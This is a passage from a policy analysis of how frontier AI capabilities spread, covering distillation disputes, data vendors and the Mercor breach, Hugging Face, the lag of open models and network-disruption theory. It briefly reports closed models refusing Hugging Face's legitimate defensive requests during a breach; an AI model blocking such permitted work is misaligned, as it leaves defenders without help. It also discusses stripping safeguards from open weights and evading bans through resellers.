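DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation in more detail. While *Nature* was reviewing its R1 paper, published in September 2025, the company told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI systems. A developer can therefore train a model on a rival's outputs without opening an account, because other people post them online.

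### How much of the progress does distillation explain?

Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. If so, their success is weaker evidence that chip controls have failed than it seems. Anthropic adds that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

Sokhansanj doubts that anyone knows enough to say this. His main counter-example is DeepSeek, which made less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February but produces some of China's strongest models. He suggests that DeepSeek's use of Claude may have been close to ordinary industry practice. Musk said at the same trial that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", and American developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

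The counter-example is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic could count only the exchanges with Claude that it detected, and OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of collecting outputs from its models too. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of their value, since a few thousand well-chosen problems with reliable scores may teach a model more than a million routine answers.

Still, large numbers of exchanges do not show that distillation caused the progress. MiniMax might have built nearly as good a model with answers from open-weight models, or with more reinforcement learning. The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the two. The accused laboratories could run this test but have no reason to publish the results. Sokhansanj proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, study whether distillation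 improves dangerous capabilities in particular, and whether existing open-weight models could provide the same help.

The uncertainty also matters for the law. Export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation when Osmonbekov (2026) wrote about the Alibaba accusations in June. Sokhansanj thinks American intellectual property law is also poorly suited to dealing with it. Distillation does not copy a model's code, copyright does not normally protect AI-written text, and answers available to any customer are hard to treat as trade secrets. He argues that giving developers new rights over their models' outputs would protect the largest companies from legitimate competitors, including those that make open models.

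He sees more promise in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Breaking a website's terms of service is generally not enough to violate the act, especially since the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). But someone who returns under a false identity after a developer has cut them off may be violating it. That would make the use of fraudulent accounts, and the resellers who run them, easier to prosecute than distillation itself, provided American authorities can reach the people responsible.

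## Data vendors and model repositories

Distillers collect a model's answers against its developer's wishes. Data vendors openly supply other training material, and repositories openly distribute whole models. Both the data and the models can be copied, so cutting off access prevents only further copies.

### What data vendors sell

The oldest product is the label. A worker marks the pedestrians in a photograph, or reads two answers from a chatbot and picks the better one. Developers use choices between answers to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. Training adjusts the scores until this formula predicts the workers' choices as well as possible:

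P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that workers will prefer A 73% of the time. The developer then trains its chatbot to write answers that score highly.

Vendors also sell tasks written by experts. Mercor, a three-year-old company with a $10 billion valuation, recruits specialists in fields from medicine to literature, as Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune. A tax lawyer might write a difficult case and a grader, which is a set of rules for scoring any answer. Finding the right tax rule might earn five points, calculating the tax three, and noting the deadline two, so an answer that gets only the calculation wrong scores seven out of ten. Software can apply the grader to thousands of attempts and supply the scores for reinforcement learning.

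A training environment also gives the model somewhere to act. It might be a copy of an accounting program filled with invented invoices, with a grader that checks the books after the model finishes.

Labels tend to lose their value faster than training environments. They often record what people thought of one model's answers, so they become less useful as models improve. Another developer can use an environment with a reliable grader to train its own model a year later, as long as the tasks are still hard enough.

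Websites and publishers sell access to existing text. Cen and colleagues cite an estimate of about $70 million for OpenAI's agreement with Reddit. Reddit has a similar agreement with Google, and both expire in 2027.

### One vendor, several developers

A vendor that works for competing developers can carry methods between them. It may sell the same tasks twice, if neither customer has paid for exclusive use. Its contractors may move from one developer's project to another's, bringing their skill at writing problems that current models fail. A vendor that receives an order for 5,000 spreadsheet tasks also learns what the customer plans to improve. A contract can forbid the vendor to resell tasks or discuss orders, but it can hardly stop people from using their experience.

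This channel mostly spreads knowledge of what to train on. This saves recipients some trial and error, but they still need chips, engineers and a strong model to start from.

According to Cen and colleagues, Scale AI prepared or labelled training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which compete with one another. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and its rivals feared that it would learn their research priorities through the company. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, and OpenAI soon confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale.

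Their fear suggests that large developers thought a vendor could carry information about methods to a competitor, and that Google and OpenAI expected to manage without Scale. It is not evidence that any method reached Meta. Scale could link competing developers only as long as they all considered it neutral, but it still found large customers elsewhere. A May 2026 Forbes article, one of the map's sources, reports a $500 million Pentagon contract, five times the size of the previous year's.

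Large buyers such as Google and OpenAI rank highest as bridges in the map's data slice, and no labelling firm is in the top ten. The score ignores the direction of links, so a company that buys from many vendors can score as high as one that sells to many customers. But a high-scoring buyer may pass none of its data on, which would make it an end point for that data. All ten companies are also seeds, while Scale and Mercor are not, so the ranking is only weak evidence that labelling firms matter less. The departures from Scale are better evidence that a single vendor is not a chokepoint, at least for a developer with money to spend elsewhere.

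### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 hackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. Thousands of companies used it, among them Mercor, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed the breach, and stolen material apparently appeared on a leak site. *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic* (Alger, 2026) gives the reported total as four terabytes.

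| Material | Evidence of exposure | Possible use to a rival developer |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' biometric data and screenshots | Reported, and the subject of lawsuits | Little, unless the screenshots show tasks |
| Slack data and internal tickets | Reportedly on the leak site | Clues about who ordered what |
| Videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems | Reportedly on the leak site | Some insight into how Mercor works with experts |
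| Source code and database records | Reportedly stolen | Details of Mercor's own software |
| Customers' datasets and project details | Unconfirmed reports | Tasks and graders to train on |

The last row matters most for the spread of capabilities, and it has the weakest evidence. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes developers' training methods as exposed, but Nolan cites only unconfirmed online reports that customers' datasets may have been compromised. The size of the theft doesn't show what was taken, because a million written tasks of 8 kilobytes each would take up 8 gigabytes, or 0.2% of four terabytes, and videos could easily fill the rest.

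Even if the thieves got customers' datasets, the theft would have transferred a capability only if another developer obtained the data, trained on it and got a better model as a result. The reports establish a theft but none of these later steps. A developer that had used the data would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which cites WIRED. Meta could probably manage the pause because it already owned almost half of Scale. Two other customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, opened investigations. Contractors also sued, and by late April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

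LiteLLM's role would be hard to see on a map of business relationships, because a company can install free software without signing a contract or announcing a partnership. Yet the software opened a path to a supplier of three frontier developers.

### Hugging Face as a hub

A model's page on Hugging Face typically holds a licence, a description called a model card, and the weights, often split into several large files. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reported over 300,000 model repositories on the platform in August 2023 and described it as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. Hugging Face now has more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users, according to Nvidia.

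Among the fifteen best-connected suppliers, Hugging Face is ninth by degree but fourth by PageRank, and it reaches 942 organisations in two steps, not far behind Google. But its SpringRank score for links that supply models is among the lowest, at −0.02. This is probably because the developers who publish models there count as its suppliers, while most of the people who download them never appear in a news article.

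Many models on Hugging Face are made from other models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer and colleagues, 2025) arranges the 1.86 million models then on the platform into family trees, each starting with a base model and branching to the models that people made from it. The links come from the models' pages, so the trees miss descendants whose makers did not name the parent. Licences often become more permissive from parent to child, sometimes in breach of the parent's terms, so a developer cannot count on its licence conditions carrying over to later models.

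There are four common kinds of descendant:

- **Fine-tuned models** come from further training. Each is a full set of weights that works without the parent.
- **Adapters** store only the changes. Suppose a layer of the parent model has a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The adapter supplies two narrow matrices, B and A, and the user's computer works out W′ = W + BA. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they hold 131,072 numbers between them, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. An adapter does nothing without its parent.
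- **Quantised models** are compressed copies with rounded weights. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a 70-billion-parameter model from 140 gigabytes to about 35, usually with some loss of quality.
- **Merged models** combine the weights of two or more related models.

### What a deletion changes

If Hugging Face deletes a base model, new users of adapters for that model have to find it elsewhere. The fine-tuned, quantised and merged versions still work, even for new users, because each has its own weights. An effective deletion would have to include these versions too, and those not labelled with their base model would be hard to find.

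Speed matters more than thoroughness. Suppose n people have downloaded a model and each of them, independently, has a probability p of posting it again. The chance that nobody does is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.5%, this chance is 95% with ten holders but under 1% with a thousand. Real holders don't act independently, and a re-posted copy may attract little notice. Still, deletion is much more promising for a variant with a handful of downloads than for a famous release.

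Closing the whole repository would do far more harm. More than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, and some of their software would fail if it could no longer fetch a model. The developers of the strongest open models could move their files to their own servers or to another repository, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, probably within days. Hobbyists and small research groups would have more trouble finding a new host and an audience. So although nearly everyone uses Hugging Face as a hub, it isn't a chokepoint for the few models that matter most to the spread of frontier capabilities.

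Defenders also use open models. When attackers broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The company turned instead to GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai), according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

### Nvidia's purchase

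In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of roughly $150 million. Estrada (2026) takes the price as a sign that Nvidia is paying mainly for Hugging Face's position at the centre of open-source AI. Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face's founders wanted to keep the platform independent.

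Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Jensen Huang, the Nvidia chief executive who negotiated the deal and campaigned for open weights, resigned in November. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Hugging Face gave no further details about the deal's status.

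Huang promised that Hugging Face would accept models from every developer and support every maker's chips. Nvidia has a commercial reason to accept every developer's models, because people who download weights need chips to run them. It has less reason to help rival chips perform well. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) suggests that other chipmakers may rely less on Hugging Face once Nvidia owns it.

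The purchase would put the leading supplier of AI chips and the largest store of open models under one owner. A government that wants to slow diffusion might find negotiations simpler, but it would face a far more powerful opponent than Hugging Face alone. The United States would gain little legal reach, since Hugging Face is already under its jurisdiction. If the owner's rivals leave Hugging Face, as Google and OpenAI left Scale, open models will be spread across more repositories, and a rule for any one of them will achieve less.

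### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to RedMonk's analysis, the model is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one widely used index and behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It ranked only tenth on an index of more practical work. Less than a week after the release, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation by Chinese companies and hinted at sanctions or a ban on American companies using Chinese models. In response, 235 companies signed an open letter against restrictions on open models.

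A ban might have reduced K3's use by American businesses, but it could not have recalled the file. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an article about a Mozilla report, gives the file's size as 1.56 terabytes. That takes about three and a half hours to download over a 1-gigabit connection, so any organisation with a good connection and enough storage can easily copy K3.

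Most people who could download K3 could not run it themselves. Mozilla lists a set-up with at least 64 AI chips. The makers of vLLM, a program for running models, recommend at least eight of Nvidia's GB300s, and several such servers for heavy use.

### How far behind are open models?

K3 also makes it possible to measure how soon an open model catches up with closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses this definition:

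lag = date of the open model's release − date when a closed model first scored as highly

K3 lagged by 95 days. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November 2026 and matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on Raschka's index, so open models as a group were 93 days behind.

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. If no other open model had overtaken K3, the lag would have exceeded six months by the time K3.1 Pro came out. A lag measured on release day is therefore the shortest that a user faces. A single test is also a poor guide. K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, but it trails the best closed models on Raschka's broader index.

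Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, close to the four months that Epoch AI had found in May 2026. It based the estimate on the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but the agreement with Epoch AI makes bias a less likely explanation for the result. Mozilla's growth rates are harder to believe, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months, which seems unlikely if open developers partly depend on learning from closed models.

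For cyber-attacks, the lag seems to be longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 performed only about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios. The simulations also had no active defenders.

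Two other groups got similar results. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, compared the length of hacking tasks that models can complete and put the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The newest estimate comes from Epoch AI. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, matches the scores that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) published that result in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

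| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capabilities | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capabilities | 3 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Length of cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

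AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months. Epoch AI's later figure is slightly higher, but Epoch AI used different tests and models, so the difference doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

A model half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Denying someone access to a newer closed model would not take that ability away.

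### How much delay access controls can buy

Suppose a group uses a new closed model through a reseller until the developer cuts it off. The group then waits for an open model that is equally good. It goes without the capability for:

months without access = L + h − c

Here L is the lag, h is the time the group needs to get the open model running, and c is how long it used the closed model before the cut-off. With a lag of four months, one month of preparation and a cut-off after two months, the group is delayed by three months. A perfect control from the first day would have delayed it by five. Stricter checks on customers can reduce c, but they can't raise the delay above L + h.

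Controls on chips or distillation might do more, because they could slow the open developers themselves, which would increase L. How much more is uncertain, because it depends on how much those developers rely on rented chips and the outputs of other companies' models.

A shortage of chips can also make h very long. A group with a single server cannot run K3 in Mozilla's set-up, and the best open model that fits on one server scores ten points below the leader on the index Mozilla used. The best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below the leader. The group could instead query a copy of K3 on someone else's servers, as many people do with open models. On the routing service OpenRouter, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights. But the group would then depend again on a supplier that can refuse its requests.

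Even a group that can run the model may not have enough computing power to use it fully. Lyptus found that raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of the tasks it could complete from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of expert work. This was a closed model, but open models probably benefit from larger budgets too. Two groups with the same weights may therefore have quite different capabilities, and a large state that wants to run thousands of copies still needs many chips.

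The lag is also a poor guide to the tools that a developer keeps to itself. A closed model may come with specialised software, private databases or a well-tested way of dividing a long task among many copies of the model. Publishing the weights of a comparable model doesn't provide these tools, although others may build substitutes.

The lag between open and closed models depends on developers continuing to publish strong open models. Meta published its Llama models but withheld the weights of their successor, Muse Spark. RedMonk finds that developers are generally taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, more often for commercial reasons than for safety. Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and K3, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen model. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing, other open models would remain. The best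 American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, so by Raschka's measure the lag could grow from roughly three months to six.

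## Cutting off a hub: the argument and its premises

Stricter checks on a closed model's customers can delay a group only until an open model catches up. To gain more time, a government could act further upstream, on the suppliers that the open developers themselves need. The case for cutting off such a hub has five premises:

1. A dangerous capability needs a continuing supply from the network.
2. Most of that supply passes through a few organisations.
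3. A government can identify those organisations in time.
4. Finding another route is slow or costly.
5. A government can use its power over a hub without soon destroying that power.

If all five premises are true, cutting off the right organisations delays diffusion. If each premise independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%. In practice, each premise fits some routes and users better than others, and a partly true premise usually shortens the delay rather than eliminating it.

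### Does the capability need a continuing supply?

Cutting off a hub does not remove a model that someone has already downloaded, so the premise fails for anyone who needs only what an existing open model can do.

A defender of the premise can reply that a model becomes less dangerous as it ages. Software companies may have used this year's model to repair the weaknesses that a hacker could exploit with last year's, though this helps only if users install the repairs. The reply is weaker for biological weapons, because a correct set of instructions still works after a better model appears. It is strongest for states, because a state that wants to keep up with its rivals must keep training new models and run many copies of them, and both take a steady supply of computing power.

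Losing control of the copies would matter less if a developer could build lasting limits into a model's weights. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, tested whether such a limit survives when another company adapts the model. Their models classified photographs of birds as land birds or water birds, and the limit was a fairness rule. In one version, the model had to label equal shares of pictures as water birds whether the background was land or water. They trained base models under rules of different strengths, then retrained the last layer of each on new pictures, producing over 10,000 models.

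Retraining could undo the rule, but it made the adapted model less accurate. The stronger the original rule, the more accuracy the model lost for a given level of fairness. The base developer's choice of rule also affected the results more than the adapter's did.

This is only mildly encouraging for dangerous capabilities. Someone who strips the safeguards from an open model wants useful answers and may not care what else gets worse. The experiment also changed only the last layer, but anyone who has the weights can retrain every layer. A developer that wants its limits to last still has to keep the weights private.

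### Random failures and targeted attacks

Much of the belief that networks depend on a few hubs comes from physics. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, the links joined nodes at random, so most nodes had about four. In the other, each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produces a scale-free network, in which the share of nodes with k links follows a power law:

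P(k) ∝ k^(−γ)

In their model, γ is 3, so nodes with 100 links are a thousand times rarer than nodes with 10. In the random network, hubs with 100 links practically never occur.

When the researchers removed 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random, the average distance between the remaining nodes didn't change, because most of the removed nodes had few links. When they removed the best-connected 5% instead, the distance doubled. In the random network, it made little difference which nodes they removed. They then kept removing the best-connected nodes until each network broke into small pieces, and did the same with maps of the internet and the web.

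| Network | Nodes | Share removed when it broke up |
|---|---|---|
| Random model | 10,000 | 28% |
| Scale-free model | 10,000 | 18% |
| Sample of the web | 325,729 | 6.7% |
| Internet | 6,209 | 3% |

These small shares still amount to many organisations. The AI map by Cen and colleagues has 4,520, so 3% would be about 136 and 18% would be more than 800. Even if the AI industry were as fragile as the internet map, a government would have to close about 136 of its best-connected organisations to break it up, and little of the lawful industry would then be left.

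The breaking point also varies between networks and between maps of the same network. *Modeling Structure and Resilience of the Dark Network* (2016) puts it at 10% for the internet and 40% for the darknet, which users reach through anonymising software. A network whose members have reason to hide may therefore survive attacks that would break an ordinary one.

Later research has questioned how common scale-free networks are. *Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2018) tested 927 network datasets from biology, technology, transport and other fields. Only 4% showed the strongest evidence of a power law, while 52% met the weakest standard, which requires only that a power law describe the data no worse than the alternatives, even if it describes them badly. One alternative is the log-normal distribution, which also allows for large hubs and can be hard to tell from a power law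 in samples of realistic size.

*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) replies that many networks fail strict tests for scale-free structure only because they are finite, and that many pass once the test allows for their size. The dispute matters less for AI policy than for physics, because a network with a few very large hubs is vulnerable to their removal whether the number of links per node follows a power law or a log-normal distribution. The AI map has such hubs.

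A more serious problem is that the physicists' results, like Borgatti's measure of fragmentation, concern how well nodes in general can reach each other, while a restricted developer needs only one working route.

### How few is "a few"?

In the map's network of established links between companies, the top 10% of companies hold 80% of the links, but that group is about 368 of 3,677 companies, which is many more than a few hubs. The compute slice is more concentrated, with its top 10% holding 85.5% of the links, but that group still includes 74 companies.

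The premise that most of the supply passes through a few nodes is more plausible if one follows the goods instead of counting links. It is true of chip production, since TSMC makes almost every advanced AI chip and Nvidia designs most of them. It is only partly true of rented computing power, because dozens of smaller firms compete with the large cloud companies. Model access is more dispersed still, because several developers offer comparable models and many resellers pass them on. The premise is false for open weights, since anyone who has the file can supply it to others.

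### Targeting with an incomplete map

A government can identify a hub like Nvidia without a map, but it needs one to find the companies that could replace that hub. Those companies are the most likely to be missing from the map. If there are ten possible replacements and each independently has an 80% chance of being on the map, the chance that all ten are on it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Cen and colleagues give figures from which one can estimate how many relationships their searches missed. They found 80.1% of their monthly relationships in a single document and 11.6% in exactly two. Ecologists face the same problem when a survey records many species only once, which suggests that it overlooked many others. The statistician Anne Chao's formula for the number overlooked is:

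unseen ≈ f₁² / 2f₂

Here f₁ is the number of relationships seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. For the map's 37,472 relationships, f₁ is about 30,000 and f₂ about 4,300, so the formula gives roughly 104,000 unseen relationships, almost three times as many as the map contains. The estimate is very rough, because search results are not a random sample of documents. It also covers only relationships reported in some public document, so any secret contracts would add to the total.

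An incomplete map of a network can have a different overall shape from the whole network. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) cites a proof that part of a scale-free network is not itself strictly scale-free. An analyst who fits a curve to a partial map may therefore misjudge how fragile the whole network is.

One police operation suggests how far practice can fall short of theory. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* (da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) examines a dark-web child abuse forum that the Brazilian Federal Police raided between 2014 and 2016. Only 7.4% of its users shared relevant material. The police would have had to target about 60% of this core to break it up completely. Their arrests had about the same effect on the network as removing people at random, perhaps because they could arrest only the people they could identify.

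A defender of hub removal can answer that AI companies are much easier to find than anonymous criminals, and that a government can demand the records of the large ones. This applies well to data centres, which use as much electricity as a town, but poorly to short-lived resellers. Closing the organisations that are easiest to identify often does the most harm to others, and the targets whose closure would do the least harm are hard to find.

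### Networks that repair themselves

Albert and colleagues removed nodes from networks that couldn't respond. In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption*, Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) used Dutch police intelligence on cannabis growers to simulate a network that could recover. When the simulated police removed someone, that person's contacts looked for a replacement among the people they could reach. Depending on the version of the simulation, they favored people with many contacts, favored people close to them in the network, or chose at random.

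The attack could leave the network stronger. *The Paradox of Intervention* (2025) reports that the average distance between members became shorter, so messages and goods needed fewer steps. It says this is expected because the replacement rules tend to link people who used to be further apart. The result therefore depends partly on how the researchers designed the recovery. Duijn and colleagues also found that the criminals become more exposed as their network becomes more efficient. They recommend acting early, before the network has reorganised, and expect success to take a long time.

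Newer research with the Dutch National Police assigned roles such as transporter, broker or financier to members of criminal networks. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025), arresting key people can split such a network, but the network often reorganises into smaller, specialised groups instead of collapsing.

The simulation in *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* was less discouraging. It compared five ways of choosing whom to remove, along with random removal, in networks that could adapt and networks that could not. Three methods used the person's position in the network, and the other two picked people who had money or the chemicals needed to make the drugs. Removing the people with the highest betweenness disrupted the network in the fewest steps. In this simulation, a replacement had to have the right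 skill.

The scale of the attack matters too. *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks* (Duxbury and Haynie, 2020) uses 16,847 drug sales between 7,295 users of a darknet market to simulate attacks on it. Removing the most important users worked well in large attacks, but when an attack reached only a small part of the market, this strategy deterred fewer sales than removing many poorly connected users or flooding the market with misleading signals. A government that can act on only a few organisations may therefore do better with a strategy other than removing hubs, though darknet drug buyers are probably easier to deter than a company that needs chips.

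### When a cut-off increases the flow

An attack can even leave a network with more traffic than before. Kosmas, Sharkey and colleagues (2020), in *Interdicting Restructuring Networks with Applications in Illicit Trafficking*, extended the maximum-flow calculation to networks that can add links after an attack:

minimum over closures of [maximum over new links of (total flow)]

The authorities choose which nodes to close, and the network's operators then add the links that restore the most flow. In a small example, closing the node that the ordinary calculation recommends raised the total flow above its original level. A dealer, for instance, might be able to sell 10 units but have buyers for only 6. If police arrest a buyer who takes 4 and the dealer then finds one who takes 7, sales rise from 6 to 9.

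The result depends on the assumption that only people who have lost a partner look for a new one. This may be realistic for dealers who distrust strangers, but cloud companies look for customers all the time. A large increase is therefore less likely in AI.

Kosmas and colleagues also show that removing people at the bottom of a drug network achieves nothing if others can easily replace them. The same applies to the invented network introduced earlier, in which source S supplies clouds A and B, and both supply reseller R, the only supplier of the restricted developer T. R is the best single company to close if T cannot replace it, but the worst if T can find another supplier overnight.

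### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear supply network resembles AI more closely than a drug gang does, because it traded in both equipment and designs. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through workshops and middlemen in several countries. In October 2003 the United States and its partners intercepted centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

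Researchers drew different lessons from the case. In *Proliferation Rings* (2004), Chaim Braun and Christopher Chyba warned that developing countries were trading nuclear technology among themselves, which would make traditional suppliers' controls less effective. In *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005), Alexander Montgomery argued that such pessimism was exaggerated and recommended acting on the networks' hubs, along with negotiations and incentives. Both works rely on the histories of a few countries, so neither can show what would have happened if Khan had stayed in business.

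Removing the hub stopped its deliveries, but the effect on each customer depended on how much it had already received. Libya still needed deliveries and expert help, and its programme ended, though years of sanctions and secret talks also contributed. Iran had obtained designs and parts much earlier and learned to build centrifuges itself, and by late 2013 it had installed about 19,000. Investigators also found digital copies of nuclear designs on the computers of Khan's associates in Switzerland, and nobody can be sure that they found every copy.

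### Where the analogies fail

Cutting a link is easier in the AI supply network than in a criminal one because most AI suppliers obey the law. A government can order a cloud company to drop one customer, and the company will usually comply, so the government doesn't have to shut it down. Drug gangs and nuclear smugglers already operate illegally, so the police have to find and arrest them one by one.

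Repair times also vary more. Replacing a drug courier takes little more than an introduction, and replacing a reseller of computing time is almost as easy, but building a new foundry for advanced chips takes years. The criminal research therefore applies fairly well to resellers and fraudulent accounts but poorly to chipmakers. Anthropic's experience with reseller networks, in which a new account replaced each banned one, looks much like the Dutch simulations.

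On the other hand, a restricted AI developer has more alternatives than most smugglers, because companies around the world are building data centres to meet lawful demand. Some of these data centres will have chips to spare. When Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips, they began renting them abroad, in data centres that lawful businesses had built.

Copying is also easier in AI than in the nuclear trade. Iran took many years to turn designs into working centrifuges, because the machines need special materials and skills that are hard to learn from a drawing. Someone who downloads a model can run it within days if the hardware is available.

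### Twelve months without R

A year in the invented network shows how much depends on the time it takes to find a replacement. T normally gets 80 units a month through R, or 960 a year, where one unit is a thousand chip-hours. Suppose the government closes R, and after three months T finds a new reseller that can supply 40 a month. T gets nothing for three months and half its usual supply for nine:

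loss = 80 × 3 + 40 × 9 = 600

If the government closes A for good instead, T keeps 30 a month through B and loses 50 × 12 = 600. T loses the same amount under both measures, but closing A also cuts off five ordinary customers who have no other supplier.

If the replacement supplies s units a month and arrives after t months, T's loss over the year is:

loss = 80t + (80 − s)(12 − t)

| Months until the replacement starts | Loss if it supplies 40 a month | Loss if it supplies 80 a month |
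|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 0 |
| 1 | 520 | 80 |
| 3 | 600 | 240 |
| 6 | 720 | 480 |
| 12 | 960 | 960 |

If the new reseller is as large as the old one, T would have to search for seven and a half months to lose as much from the closure of R as from the closure of A. If the new reseller is only half as large, the search time matters less, and T loses 480 even if it finds the reseller at once. A government that cannot stop T from finding new resellers may therefore still gain a good deal by keeping them small.

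T may also lose less than 600 if A is closed. B has 20 units a month to spare, and if it passes them on to R from the start, T's loss falls to 360. That is less than T loses when R is closed and its replacement is small, however long the search takes.

Losses over a year are not the same as delay. Suppose T needs 960 units for one training run, which it would normally finish in 12 months:

- With R closed and a reseller of 40 from the fourth month, the run takes 3 + 960/40 = 27 months, a delay of 15.
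- With A closed and 30 a month from B, it takes 960/30 = 32 months, a delay of 20.
- With R closed and a reseller of 80 from the fourth month, it takes 15 months, a delay of 3.

In the first two cases, T loses the same amount of computing power in the first year, but the delays differ by five months because its supply differs afterwards. In reality, T would probably finish sooner in all three cases, because developers keep finding ways to train a model with less computing power.

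The government can also close each new reseller as it finds it. If T always needs t months to find a reseller and the government needs d months to discover and close it, T's average monthly supply in the long run is:

average = s × d / (t + d)

Suppose each reseller supplies 40 units a month, T takes three months to find one, and the government takes three months to cut it off. T then averages 20 units a month and loses 720 units over the year. If T learns to find a reseller in one month while the government still takes three to cut it off, T's average rises to 30 units a month, the same as T would get with A closed.

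Police face the same race against a network's recovery. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, an analysis of Brazilian police intelligence, points out that a network takes time to settle after an attack. If the police strike again before then, they can treat the network as fixed and ignore its ability to recover. A government would need to act within weeks against resellers, but it has years to act against chipmakers.

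### Using a hub's power without losing it

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) describes two ways a state can use a hub on its territory. It can deny others access to the hub (the chokepoint effect) or collect information that passes through it (the panopticon effect). Both require legal authority over the hub and institutions capable of exercising that authority. But even a successful cut-off gives everyone who depends on the hub a reason to look for alternatives.

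One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European law and American pressure, which made it much harder for Iran to receive payments for its oil.

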